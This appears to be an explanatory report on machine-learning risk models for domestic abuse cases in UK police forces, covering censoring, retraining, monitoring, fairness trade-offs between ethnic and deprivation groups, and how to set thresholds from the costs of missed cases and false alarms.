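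This is called censoring, or the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with American bail decisions. If a defendant stays in jail because he cannot pay bail, the court never learns what he would have done if released. The problem is easier to overlook in domestic abuse files because they contain an outcome for every case.

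Censoring can distort a model's training as well as the officers' results. To test for distortion in training, Grogger and colleagues removed all the high-risk calls from the training data and rebuilt their models. With missed attacks weighted ten times as heavily as false alarms, the rebuilt history model found 1,339 attacks, compared with 1,330 before, with about the same number of flags. The protection had therefore distorted the model very little, but this check cannot correct the officers' results.

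*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies that deal with censoring by using some courts' near-random assignment of judges. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so the behaviour of those whom only lenient judges would release shows what similar defendants detained by strict judges might have done. Police forces cannot use this method because they do not send officers to calls at random.

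*Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) sets out an alternative, which *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) explains with data from Greater Manchester. A causal forest, which is a random forest designed to estimate effects, compares calls that officers gave a high grade with calls that had similar records but no high grade. It estimates how much the high grade reduced the chance of violence in each case, and the researchers use that estimate to work out what would probably have happened without the protection. If 15 per cent of one kind of high-grade call led to an attack and protection cut the risk by 5 percentage points, the risk without protection would have been 20 per cent.

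The method works only if officers' choice of which calls to flag is effectively random among calls with the same records. Grogger argues that this is plausible because the records include every DASH answer and a measure of how readily each officer gives a high grade. But an officer who hears terror in a victim's voice may flag her for that reason, which the records don't include. Flagged women would then be in more danger than unflagged women with the same records, and the method would underestimate both the protection that flagging provides and the officers' skill.

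After the adjustment, officers had more hits and fewer false alarms, but their predictions were still poor, and in some cases worse than chance. The adjustment probably changed so little because the protection itself had little effect. Grogger estimates that a high grade reduced repeat violence by 0.7 percentage points, which he treats as no effect. Across the 1,380 flagged calls in the earlier test, that would be about ten prevented attacks. Adding these would raise the number of attacks officers found from 215 to about 225, still less than half of the model's 456.

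Criminal charges had a much larger effect. Grogger estimates that charging the perpetrator reduced repeat violence by about 5 percentage points, or 40 per cent of the usual rate. A model that ignores this will underestimate the danger from the kinds of men whom police usually charge, because the charges prevented many of the attacks they would otherwise have committed.

### Where officers go wrong

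In the same work, Grogger looked for the causes of officers' mistakes by comparing how much each DASH answer raised the chance of a high grade with how much it raised the chance of further violence. A threat to kill the victim raised the chance of a high grade by 11.5 percentage points more than it raised the chance of violence. The gap was 9.2 points for threats to children and 8.4 points for an injury in the current incident. But officers gave too little weight to the perpetrator's alcohol and drug problems, which predict further violence and are present in nearly 40 per cent of incidents.

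Some of this apparent overreaction may be sensible. The study's outcome measure treats a black eye and a permanent disability as equal. An officer who takes a death threat seriously may be trying to prevent a killing, but killings are too rare to affect the results.

In the 2026 paper, Grogger and colleagues found that more skilled officers improved their predictions by using information from outside the questionnaire, while less skilled officers made theirs less accurate by using it. A score could therefore help one officer and lead another to discard a sound judgement. A trial can detect this only if officers record their own risk grade before they see the score.

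### DARAT in Hampshire and Thames Valley

Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published their description of DARAT on 29 February 2024 and had not updated it by May 2026. The description says the tool is in development and that officers do not use it to make decisions. An initial model was 20 percentage points more accurate than DASH at sorting cases into standard, medium and high risk, and nearly three times as good at finding the most harmful outcomes.

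These results are hard to interpret because the forces do not say how many cases each method flagged. They also judged DASH by definitions written for DARAT, and found that DASH was right in 46.83 per cent of cases. In DARAT, "standard" means no domestic offending in the follow-up period, and any less serious offence makes a case "medium". Officers who graded a case standard under DASH were not predicting that there would be no further offending. Part of the 20-point gain may therefore come from training the model on definitions that officers had never used.

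The data also cover an unusual period. The model uses incidents from March 2017 to March 2020, with follow-up until March 2021, so some or all of the follow-up for the last year of cases took place during the pandemic. Both forces recognise this and plan to monitor the effect. A test on incidents from 2022 onwards would show whether the model still works under ordinary conditions.

### West Yorkshire's Domestic Abuse Assessment Tool

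West Yorkshire's tool, known as DAAT, is closer to use. For each new case, it predicts whether the next year will bring no further domestic abuse, a less serious incident or a more serious one. It draws on 786,632 domestic abuse incidents and crimes recorded between 2010 and 2022. The Cambridge centre trained it on about a quarter of a million of these and tested it on another quarter of a million, though the ICO report gives no results from that test.

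When the report came out in October 2025, the force was due to start a six-month trial in Leeds by the end of the year, with accuracy measured after 12 months. It is unclear whether the trial began on schedule. If it began that autumn and follows every case for a full year, the results cannot be complete before spring 2027.

The force first planned a shadow pilot but switched to a trial in which officers see the scores. Officers are supposed to make their own assessment first, then compare it with the prediction and justify their decision. The force will compare DAAT with DASH every month and count missed cases and false alarms, including by demographic group. It will also ask officers and the agencies at multi-agency conferences for feedback. The ICO advised the force to record every disagreement between an officer and the tool, and warned that officers may overrule correct scores.

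Skipping the shadow pilot makes accuracy harder to measure. If officers protect a victim because of a high score and no attack follows, the score will look like a false alarm, so more effective protection will make the tool appear less accurate. Even a few months of hidden scores would have given the force predictions that could not have influenced anyone.

A stronger trial would show the scores to a random half of the supervising teams and hide them from the rest, while every victim still had the DASH interview and the usual protection. The force could then compare rates of serious harm in the two halves. But this would take far more cases than Leeds can supply in six months. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in serious harm from 3.6 to 3.2 per cent requires about 33,000 cases in each half, and the whole of West Yorkshire recorded only about 60,000 a year. The Leeds trial can show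 whether officers change their grades and whether the tool identifies more of the right cases, but probably not whether fewer victims come to harm.

### Retraining on changed outcomes

Models become less accurate as conditions change, so a force has to retrain them on newer cases. By then, the old model will have influenced what happened in those cases.

Suppose 20 per cent of victims with a certain police history suffer serious harm, and the threshold for high risk is 10 per cent. The model flags everyone in this group, the police protect them, and the rate falls to 8 per cent. A new model trained on these results gives the same group a score of 8 per cent, because the results record how often they were harmed while protected. The new model therefore does not flag them, the protection ends, and the rate returns to 20 per cent.

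The usual safeguard is a hold-out group of cases that the model does not influence, whose outcomes can be used for retraining. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police call this ethically complicated and say they must find a solution before using DARAT on live cases. Withholding all protection from people at high risk would be indefensible, but withholding only the score is easier to defend until a trial shows that the score helps. After that, a force could instead record what protection each victim received and estimate its effect, as Grogger and colleagues did, although this depends on the same assumption about unrecorded danger.

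Prison causes a related problem, since a man in custody can look safe just because he had no opportunity to offend. The two forces plan to obtain prison data and remove these cases. This is better than counting the men as low risk, but it also removes some of the most dangerous people from the training data. The model's predictions about similar men would then be based on men the courts did not imprison.

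The forces think earlier police action probably had little effect on their existing data, since officers graded few cases as high risk and little was known about what prevents abuse. The near-zero effect in Manchester supports this. But the assumption would no longer hold if DARAT succeeded in directing help that works, so the forces would have to recheck it before each retraining.

### Changes in recording

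A model can also fail when police change how they record crimes or which forms they use. DAAT's data end in 2022, before the May 2023 change in recording rules, so a man who behaves as before may now have fewer crimes on file and receive a lower score. West Yorkshire also plans to replace DASH with DARA for frontline officers, and DARAT uses DASH answers. Any model that relies on those answers will lose them when its force switches to another form.

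West Yorkshire has promised to review DAAT after major changes like these and to retrain it if its accuracy suffers. Getting the data for this takes two years, because the force must collect a year of cases under the new rules and follow each one for a year. In the meantime, a force can sometimes recount the crimes in its old files under the new rules, for example by keeping only the most serious crime from each report, and retrain the model on the results.

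Hampshire and Thames Valley Police plan a dashboard, checked weekly at first, that tracks both the model's inputs and the accuracy of its predictions. Monitoring the inputs gives an earlier warning, because a sudden fall in the average number of past crimes shows up within weeks. Comparing predicted with recorded harm takes longer and doesn't show why the two differ. If the model predicts 360 serious cases in 10,000 and the police record 250, there may have been less violence, better protection, fewer reports or a new counting rule. Hospital or survey data can help separate these explanations.

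### When to stop a trial

The dashboard is meant to send an alert when DARAT's performance falls outside an acceptable range, and West Yorkshire is developing early warnings so that bias does not go uncorrected for a year. Neither published plan gives the figures that would end a trial. A force should set those figures before the trial starts, while nobody's reputation depends on the result.

The force would be justified in switching off the scores the same day if they arrive after officers have made their decisions, or if the system fails to connect a suspect's records. Thames Valley and Hampshire have found people with several identity numbers in their files, so a violent man's earlier offences could be missing from his score. The force should also stop using the scores if officers begin lowering their own grades because of low scores, unless earlier tests have shown that low scores are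 reliable.

Poor accuracy takes longer to detect. In 1,000 cases like those in Turner and colleagues' data, the model would find about seven of the 36 future victims and officers would find between one and three, so chance differences in a few cases could make officers look better than the model. A sensible rule would set a minimum number of serious-harm cases before comparing the two, and end the trial if the model had not found more of those cases than officers did using the same number of flags.

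A single death should prompt an immediate review but not automatically end the trial, since officers' grades also miss most victims. The review should establish whether the model gave a low score, whether anyone relied on it and what the officer had recorded beforehand. Both tools are designed to run alongside DASH, so a force can switch off the scores and still assess every victim, provided its officers have kept doing the interviews.

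## Comparing the errors between groups

A model can find more future victims than officers do and still miss a much larger share of them in one ethnic group than in another. The overall error rates don't show this, because they mostly reflect the largest group. A police force has to calculate the rates for each group separately and then decide which differences are unfair. That decision depends on how the force defines equal treatment, and the usual definitions conflict.

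### Five standards of equal treatment

| Standard | When the model scores a victim | When the model scores a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates | Future victims in every group have the same chance of an offer of help | Men who will attack again have the same chance of facing restrictions, which protects their partners |
| Equal false positive rates | Women in no danger have the same chance of needless visits and questions | Men who will not attack again have the same chance of avoiding restrictions |
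| Equal precision | Flags are right equally often, so services have no reason to doubt those for one group | A high-risk label has equally strong grounds in every group |
| Calibration within groups | A score of 5 per cent means the same danger for every woman | A score of 5 per cent means the same chance of further violence from every man |
| Similar treatment of similar people | Two women with the same history get the same score | Two men with the same record get the same score |

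For victims, the true positive rate matters most, because a missed victim may be badly hurt, while a false alarm usually brings an offer of help. Turner and colleagues treat false alarms mainly as a burden on overstretched services. The ICO told West Yorkshire Police that false alarms can also harm people, because needless police intervention can restrict their freedom of movement or association.

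Comparing false positive rates is the main safeguard for suspects. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that if a high score brings a stricter penalty, people who do not reoffend face stricter penalties on average when their group has a higher false positive rate. Suppose every flag led to an order to leave the family home, and the false positive rate was 5 per cent in one group and 2 per cent in another. Of every 10,000 suspects in each group who would not have offended again, 500 in the first group and 200 in the second would have to leave home.

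*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where people drew a similar line between victims and suspects. Thirty police officers, community representatives and academics worked in small groups to judge 13 police uses of AI. All four groups that rated the prediction of reoffending called it an unacceptable risk, and they objected to the idea itself rather than to how a force might carry it out. Two groups said predicting who will become a victim was unacceptable, while three would allow it with rigorous checks. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on race, so these ratings do not measure public opinion.

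A couple's domestic abuse score is often used both to help the victim and to restrict the suspect. Turner and colleagues compared errors only by the victim's ethnicity, so their results cannot show whether the model wrongly flags suspects from one group more often. A police force would need to compare errors by both the victim's and the suspect's ethnicity.

The similar treatment standard requires a definition of "similar". Two women with two earlier police calls each look alike in the data, but if one belongs to a community that reports half as large a share of its abuse as the other's, her two calls probably represent more violence.

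Some researchers add a sixth standard, flagging the same share of every group. Chouldechova sets it aside as hard to justify for predicting reoffending, because it ignores any real difference in risk. It is more attractive if recorded differences between groups come mainly from unequal reporting.

### Why no model can meet them all

The conflict follows from arithmetic. In a group of 10,000 people with a base rate of 5 per cent, 500 will become victims. A model with a true positive rate of 19 per cent finds 95 of them. If its precision is 16 per cent, those 95 are among about 594 people it flags, and the other 499 are false alarms. The false positive rate is therefore 499 out of the 9,500 people who do not become victims, or 5.3 per cent.

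Chouldechova writes the same steps as a formula, where *p* is the base rate:

*false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate*

In a second group with the same precision and true positive rate but a base rate of 2 per cent, the model finds 38 of 200 victims and raises about 200 false alarms among the 9,800 people who are not victims, a false positive rate of 2.0 per cent. No change to the model's design can alter this rate while the other three quantities stay the same, because the base rate, precision and true positive rate together determine it.

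A force that wanted equal false positive rates would have to give up either equal precision or equal true positive rates. It could hold precision at 16 per cent in both groups and lower the first group's false positive rate to 2 per cent, but the model would then find only 37 of that group's 500 victims instead of 95. If it instead accepted unequal precision, with a true positive rate of 19 per cent and a false positive rate of 3.6 per cent in both groups, about 22 per cent of flags would be correct in the first group and 10 per cent in the second.

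This arithmetic explains a well-known American dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were right equally often for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 of the defendants and found that 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white ones had reoffended. With base rates that far apart, COMPAS could not meet both Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's.

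Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result that does not depend on a threshold. When two groups have different base rates, a model calibrated within each group cannot also have equal average scores across the groups for both future victims and everyone else. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every victim scores 100 per cent and everyone else scores zero. Suppose that in both groups future victims average 10 per cent and other people 3 per cent. A calibrated model's average score for a group equals the group's base rate, and with these averages that happens only if the base rate is 3.2 per cent, so both groups must have that base rate.

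Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The result applies to human judgement as well, so keeping officers' grades instead of using a model doesn't avoid the choice between standards.

#### Calibrated but useless

Calibration is the obvious standard when officers see a score and make their own decision because, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out, it tests the score itself and needs no threshold. However, a calibrated score can still be unfair to a group.

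Suppose that in the group with a 2 per cent base rate, 1,000 women have partners with recent charges and face a 10 per cent risk, while the other 9,000 face a risk of about 1.1 per cent. A model that ignored charges for this group would score everyone at 2 per cent. It would be perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 6 per cent it would flag nobody. A model that used the charges would flag the 1,000 women at higher risk, who include half of the 200 victims.

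*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) compares this to redlining, in which American lenders rejected whole neighbourhoods without assessing individual borrowers. It warns that nobody can detect the manipulation from the scores and outcomes alone. Calculating an AUC for each group would show that the scores were uninformative for one of them, but not whether better scores were possible.

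### Results by ethnicity and deprivation

Turner and colleagues tested their model separately by the victim's ethnicity, as officers had recorded it, and by the deprivation of the area. The model used deprivation as an input but not ethnicity, and applied one threshold to everybody. These are the recorded rates for partner violence:

| Victim's group | Share of cases | Serious harm within a year | Graded high risk by officers |
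|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4.9% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Black | 3.3% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| European | 57.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Ethnicity not recorded | 34.4% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Most deprived tenth of areas | 37.1% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Second and third tenths | 32.4% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Fourth to sixth tenths | 19.6% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Least deprived four tenths | 10.9% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The base rates differ between areas, so the conflict between standards applies here too. If the model had a precision of 16 per cent and a true positive rate of 19 per cent in every area, its false positive rate would be about 4.5 per cent in the most deprived areas and 2.7 per cent in the least deprived.

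Officers graded Asian and Black victims as high risk more often than white victims, although the police later recorded less serious harm to them. The gap is wider for abuse by other relatives, where officers graded 3.3 per cent of Asian victims as high risk and the police later recorded serious harm to 1.0 per cent. Officers may overestimate the danger to these victims, or the danger may be real but later attacks go unreported. The model learns from recorded harm, so it would probably flag fewer Asian and Black victims than officers do. That would be an improvement if officers overestimate the danger, but it would leave victims less protected if attacks go unreported.

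Turner and colleagues found that the model had a higher true positive rate and higher precision than officers using DASH in every ethnic and deprivation group. They conclude that "everyone" benefited, although gaps between groups remained. They publish the error rates for each group only as a chart, so readers cannot calculate the exact gaps.

As in the overall results, officers probably flagged only about half as many cases as the model in these tests. If that is true within each group, any group where the model appeared to find less than twice as many victims as officers did may not have gained from it. The larger groups almost certainly gained, because the model found more than twice as many victims overall.

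#### A third of victims with no recorded ethnicity

Ethnicity was missing for 34.4 per cent of partner-violence victims, ten times as many as officers recorded as Black. The police recorded serious harm half as often for these victims as for white victims. Turner and colleagues suggest that officers may leave the field blank when a case seems minor, which would make the recorded rates of serious harm too high in every named group. If officers do this more for some groups than others, the ranking of the groups could also be wrong.

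The possible effect is large. The data covered about 60,000 couples, including about 2,000 with a victim recorded as Black. If the cases with missing ethnicity had the same ethnic mix as the complete ones, they would include about 1,000 more Black victims. Because the rate of harm was lower in those cases, including them would reduce the rate for Black victims from 3.6 to about 3.1 per cent. The true positive rate could also rise or fall, because the model may rank the cases with missing ethnicity better or worse than the others.

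### Is improvement for every group enough?

There is a strong argument for accepting a model that helps every group, even if it helps some more than others. If a police force rejected it, victims in all groups would be left with a worse method, which could miss people the model would have identified. That method may be unequal too. Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks* (2025) reports the criminologist Sarah Pemberton's view that DASH fails to reflect the lives of victims from the "global majority", a term for people who are not white.

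But several models may pass this test, which gives no way to choose between them. Suppose a force has 288 future victims in its majority group and 72 in a minority, and officers find 10 per cent of each. Model X finds 24 per cent of the majority victims and 11 per cent of the minority, or 77 people in all. Model Y finds 20 per cent of both, or 72 people. Both models find more victims in each group than the officers do. Model X finds more people overall, but model Y finds 14 of the minority victims where X finds 8. A force that had tested only X could truthfully say that both groups benefited, but it wouldn't know that another model would have found more of the minority victims.

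The model is also better only at predicting recorded harm, so the improvement may not extend to a group whose victims rarely report abuse. If the force flags more cases than before, it can restrict more suspects who would not have offended, even if the model identifies more true cases.

Jorgensen and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants first asked whether a tool works and brings a real benefit, then whether that benefit reaches everyone. This is a better test than asking only whether every group's results improve, because it includes how the benefit is shared. A police force should require improvement in every group before using a model, then compare the alternatives that meet this minimum.

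### How much 72 victims can show

The force can compare groups only if it can measure each group's error rates reliably, which is often impossible for minorities. A group of 2,000 cases with a base rate of 3.6 per cent has about 72 serious outcomes, roughly the number of Black victims with recorded serious harm in Turner and colleagues' data. If the model finds 14 of them, its true positive rate is about 19 per cent, but it could easily have found a few more or fewer by chance, which would change the rate.

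The usual margin of error for a percentage like this is:

*1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 72) = 0.09*

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 28 per cent. The same data include about 1,500 serious outcomes for white victims, so the margin of error for that group is only 2 points. If the model found 19 per cent of white victims and 11 per cent of Black victims, a test of this size would probably not detect the difference.

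Turner and colleagues ran the test 500 times, splitting the same cases differently each time. Repetition makes the average more stable but does not solve this problem, because the average still describes the same 72 people. To reduce the margin to 3 points, a force would need about 660 serious outcomes, or more than 18,000 cases, from that one group.

In a small group, a force can measure the false positive rate more precisely than other error rates, but this rate matters least to victims. The false positive rate in this group depends on the 1,928 people without the outcome and has a margin of error of less than 1 point. Precision depends on about 84 flags and has a margin of about 8 points. If a report finds equal false positive rates but doesn't cover missed victims, the reason may simply be that the false positive rate is easier to measure.

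Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police list "fairness gerrymandering" among the risks of DARAT, where a model becomes fairer to broad groups but less fair to combinations of them. Suppose a model finds 28 per cent of victims in each of two groups, young white people and older Black people, but only 10 per cent in each of two others, older white people and young Black people. With equal numbers of victims in the four groups, the true positive rate would be 19 per cent for each ethnicity and each age group, so the disparity would be visible only in the combinations. Turner and colleagues did not examine combinations. Checking only protected characteristics would also miss some groups, such as women without children, whose scores have become an issue in Spain's VioGén.

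### West Yorkshire's bias-testing plan

West Yorkshire Police plan to test DAAT for bias by comparing it with DASH. The Cambridge centre that built the tool will count true and false positives and negatives for groups defined by characteristics such as race, gender, sexual orientation, disability and faith, wherever the force has the data. The force will give most weight to false negatives (missed cases) and false positives (false alarms), and will check whether these errors are more frequent with DAAT than with DASH alone, by more than chance would explain.

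A plan that compares DAAT only with DASH has the same weakness as the argument that improvement for every group is enough. DAAT could pass by being slightly better than a poor method for each group, even if the gaps between groups grew. The ICO's report says that good results would show DAAT to be better across "most" groups, which leaves open what the force would do about the others.

A test for statistical significance also favours the tool when groups are small. Across the whole force, a group that made up 3.3 per cent of cases would account for only about 2,000 cases a year, and a six-month trial in Leeds would include far fewer. With so few cases, even a serious rise in missed victims could look like chance. The force should publish the margin of error for each group next to the result.

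DAAT has three possible predictions, so the force must also decide what counts as an error. If a woman is then seriously assaulted, predicting no further abuse is a worse error than predicting a less serious incident, but a simple count of missed cases would include both equally.

The ICO warned the force against collecting more data to make up for small samples. More information about a minority could make the model more accurate for its members, but the police would also be collecting more about them than about other people. The ICO thought this could treat the minority unfairly and add to existing imbalances of power. It recommended human intervention, governance controls and a public explanation of how the force makes the tool fair.

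The warning is right about new questions and new surveillance, but it is less persuasive as a reason to leave gaps in the data a force already collects. Officers could record the ethnicity of every victim instead of only those whose cases seem serious, and forces could combine their test results without sharing individual files. Both changes would improve the test without singling out a minority.

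If the testing finds discrimination, the ICO expects West Yorkshire to look for the cause before choosing a remedy. If the training data reflects past discrimination, the remedy might be to change how the model learns or to make an adjustment after training. If there is too little data on a small group, neither might be needed.

### Remedies and what they cost

#### Separate thresholds

A force could set a lower threshold for the group whose victims the model misses more often. This is the most direct way to equalise true positive rates, but the force would be treating two women with the same score differently because of their group, which raises legal questions. If the scores are accurate, the force would also identify fewer victims, because it would pass over a woman with a 12 per cent risk in one group to protect a woman with an 8 per cent risk in another.

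Different thresholds would treat equal danger equally if one group's scores are too low because its victims report less. If they report half as much of the harm as victims in another group, a score of 5 per cent in their group represents the same danger as 10 per cent in the other. The force would need to know only the ratio between the two reporting rates, not the rates themselves. But a wrong estimate of that ratio would create a new inequality, so the estimate should come from hospital or survey data.

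Essex Police faced a similar trade-off with live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, the force paused its use in March 2026 after a study it had commissioned found that the system performed differently for Black people. A threshold that prevented false identifications of Black people made the system more likely to miss wanted people who were not Black than those who were.

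#### Reweighting and fairness constraints

The builders can instead change how the model learns, most simply by counting each case from a small group several times in training so that the model fits that group better. This can help if different facts predict harm in that group. However, it adds no information, and counting 72 outcomes five times each also gives any coincidences among them five times the weight.

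In *Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning* (2023), Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues used 14,360 records of young people in Leicestershire to model who needed the council's early support for families. They tried to narrow the differences between groups in the share of missed cases by adjusting the model's thresholds and, separately, by repeatedly refitting it with new weights. Both methods narrowed the differences but increased the share of cases missed overall.

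The original model missed 19 per cent of the girls who needed support and 16 per cent of the boys. This difference was small enough to be due to chance, and Lima Neto and colleagues concluded that the model was not biased by gender. The model also missed 33 per cent of the young people in a third gender category who needed support, but they left that category out of the significance test because it made up only 0.4 per cent of the data. That 33 per cent probably represents about two missed cases out of six, too few to show whether the model was fair to this group.

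In a larger study from New Zealand, *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, Barmomanesh (2025) predicted whether children reported to child protection services would have further recorded concerns within four years. The first model ranked children by risk about equally well among Māori and other children, with similar precision, but its false positive rate was almost twice as high for Māori children. Barmomanesh then refitted the model with a constraint that limited the differences between the groups.

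| | Māori children, before | Māori children, after | Other children, before | Other children, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 86% | 79% | 64% | 74% |
| False positive rate | 62% | 52% | 32% | 43% |
| Precision | 71% | 73% | 68% | 64% |

The AUC for all children fell only slightly with the constraint, from 0.719 to 0.712. However, the published rates imply that the constrained model flags 81 fewer of every 1,000 Māori children, of whom 43 would have had further concerns and 38 would not. It flags about 104 more of every 1,000 other children, and slightly over half of those extra flags are wrong. Calibration also got worse, so the same score no longer corresponded to the same risk in both groups.

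This change is a real gain if the investigations that follow referrals mainly harm Māori families, because it avoids 38 needless ones. But if investigations mainly bring help, 43 children have lost that help for the sake of fairness to their group. When a domestic abuse model is used to offer support to victims, it would be very hard to defend a fairness remedy that lowers the true positive rate for the group the remedy is meant to protect.

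Barmomanesh also compared the constrained model with social workers' existing decisions. The model identified 77 per cent of the children with later concerns, compared with 62 per cent for social workers. Some of this gain comes from referring more children overall, 64 per cent rather than 53 per cent. The figures for existing decisions by ethnic group do not agree with the overall figures, so they cannot show which group would benefit most.

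#### Better records

Better data can reduce errors instead of moving them between groups. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019) describes an American model that left out earlier arrests for minor offences such as loitering, where police have wide discretion, and kept arrests for serious crimes, which often have an identifiable victim. Leaving out the minor arrests removes some of the effect of heavier policing on a suspect's record.

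Turner and colleagues considered a similar change but noted that far fewer abusers have serious charges on file, and that counts of all charges predicted harm better than counts of serious charges alone. A police force that makes the change should check how many more victims the model misses in each group.

#### Human review

The ICO's preferred remedy for small groups is to have trained officers consider the score alongside everything else they know. This could help where the model has too little data, because an officer can ask a woman about her circumstances directly. But review works only if officers' corrections are more accurate than the scores, and the evidence on their DASH grades gives little reason to assume they are.

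Officers may also bring their own assumptions. In the workshop, one group worried that people see Black women as "less vulnerable" and that the training data would reflect this. In Turner and colleagues' figures, officers graded Black victims high risk more often than white victims, which doesn't fit that pattern. Officers could still be underestimating the risk to Black women, though, because Black women may have to be in greater danger before they call the police.

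The record of disagreements that the ICO recommended can also show whether the tool is fair on its own or depends on officers to correct it. West Yorkshire could use the record to calculate each group's error rates from the scores alone and again from the final grades. If the gap in missed victims is wider in the final grades, officers' reviews are adding to the inequality and the force should change how officers use the score.

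## Deciding what a high score leads to

A false alarm can lead to an unneeded phone call or a night in a cell, depending on what officers do when the model flags someone. The model's false positive rate is the same either way, so a police force has to decide how officers will respond before it can judge whether that rate is acceptable.

| Action after a flag | What a false alarm costs, and who bears it |
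|---|---|
| Phone call offering support | A few minutes for the victim and the caller, but more if a controlling partner overhears |
| Unrequested police visit | The couple lose some privacy, and the visit may start an argument |
| Multi-agency conference | Several services learn private details that the victim may not have agreed to share |
| Child-protection referral | Parents and children go through an investigation |
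| Arrest, or an order to leave home | The suspect loses his liberty or home, and the family may lose his income |
| Detention before trial | The suspect may lose months of liberty and his job |

A missed case mainly harms the victim and any children, whichever action the force had planned.

Hampshire and Thames Valley Police plan two uses for DARAT. A supervising officer would see the score while deciding the risk grade, which helps determine what protection the victim gets. The forces would also use scores to select suspects for behaviour programmes or closer supervision. They list misuse as a risk, because police could take actions that the public and the forces' ethics committee would not accept. They want the committee to be able to check what the scores lead to.

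The severity of an action doesn't show whether it works. Queensland tried GPS trackers on high-risk domestic violence offenders in 2019, and a report found that the trial had failed. The state government decided in 2025 to introduce them anyway, according to Finney Mejía in *Queensland to roll out GPS trackers for DV perpetrators despite failed trial*.

### Calculating a threshold from the costs

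Suppose a missed case is *R* times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed case costs *R*. For someone whose risk is *p*, flagging is a mistake only if no attack was coming, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. Not flagging is a mistake only if an attack was coming, so its expected cost is *p* × *R*. Flagging is the better choice when:

*1 − p < p × R, or equivalently p > 1 ÷ (1 + R)*

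One model needs a different threshold for each action its scores can lead to. If a missed case is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1 per cent. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 4.8 per cent. For detention, people might judge that a missed assault is only twice as bad as locking up a harmless man for months, which gives a threshold of 33 per cent.

The risk of a very rare outcome can justify only very mild actions. Police Professional's *Can we predict domestic homicide?* reports that 99.87 per cent of people with jealous and controlling behaviour did not go on to kill or seriously harm anyone. Acting on the remaining 0.13 per cent risk makes sense only if a missed case is at least about 770 times as bad as a false alarm. It is reasonable to consider a death that much worse than an unneeded phone call, but not that much worse than a needless arrest.

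The formula assumes that the scores are well calibrated and that the action always prevents the attack. If it prevents only a share *e* of attacks, the threshold rises to 1 ÷ (1 + *e* × *R*). With an attack 20 times as bad as a needless intervention, the thresholds are:

| Share of attacks the action prevents | Threshold |
|---|---|
| All | 4.8% |
| 40% | 11.1% |
| 30% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 33.3% |
| None | Never act |

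The reduction that Grogger estimated for a high-risk grade in Manchester is only about 6 per cent of the usual rate of repeat violence. Even if that effect is real, the threshold would be nearly 50 per cent, and couples on their eighth or later call had an average risk of only 28.8 per cent. A force in this position should improve the protection it offers before it pays for better predictions.

### When staffing sets the threshold

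When choosing a threshold, police usually start from the number of cases they can handle. In Turner and colleagues' data, just over a quarter of partner-violence cases had a predicted risk of 4 per cent or more, so a threshold of 4.8 per cent could flag several times as many people as the force usually protected.

Ranking cases by score and taking as many as staff can manage is a sensible way to use limited places, but it implies a value for *R* that nobody has chosen. If the last case to get a place has a risk of 10 per cent, the force is acting as though a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. If a budget cut then raises the threshold to 20 per cent, the implied figure falls to 4, even though assaults are no less serious.

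The force should publish the cost-based threshold, the threshold its staffing allows, and the number of people whose scores fall between the two. These people are in enough danger to justify help but do not get it, and a council or ministry could use the number to see what more staff could achieve.

Flagging more cases without adding staff can also harm victims. CEP reports that when police workloads rise, domestic abuse victims are more likely to withdraw their statements.

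### Who should choose the cost ratio

The researchers who build these models have mostly declined to choose a ratio. Grogger and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15 to 1 without endorsing any of them. Berk and Sorenson (2019), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events*, used 10 to 1 as a placeholder and said the choice is a policy preference that belongs to the people it affects.

Model developers should leave open how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, because police records cannot show how bad an unwanted visit is. The elected body that oversees the force should make that choice, separately for each action, after hearing from survivors, people police have wrongly investigated, and the services that would respond. It should also approve the rules for overriding a score. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police expect to require more evidence from an officer who lowers DARAT's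 grade than from one who raises it, which also treats missed cases as worse than false alarms.

In both of these studies, "10 to 1" means that the model produced about ten false alarms for every missed case. Whoever chooses the ratio needs to know that this is different from judging one missed case to be as bad as ten false alarms.

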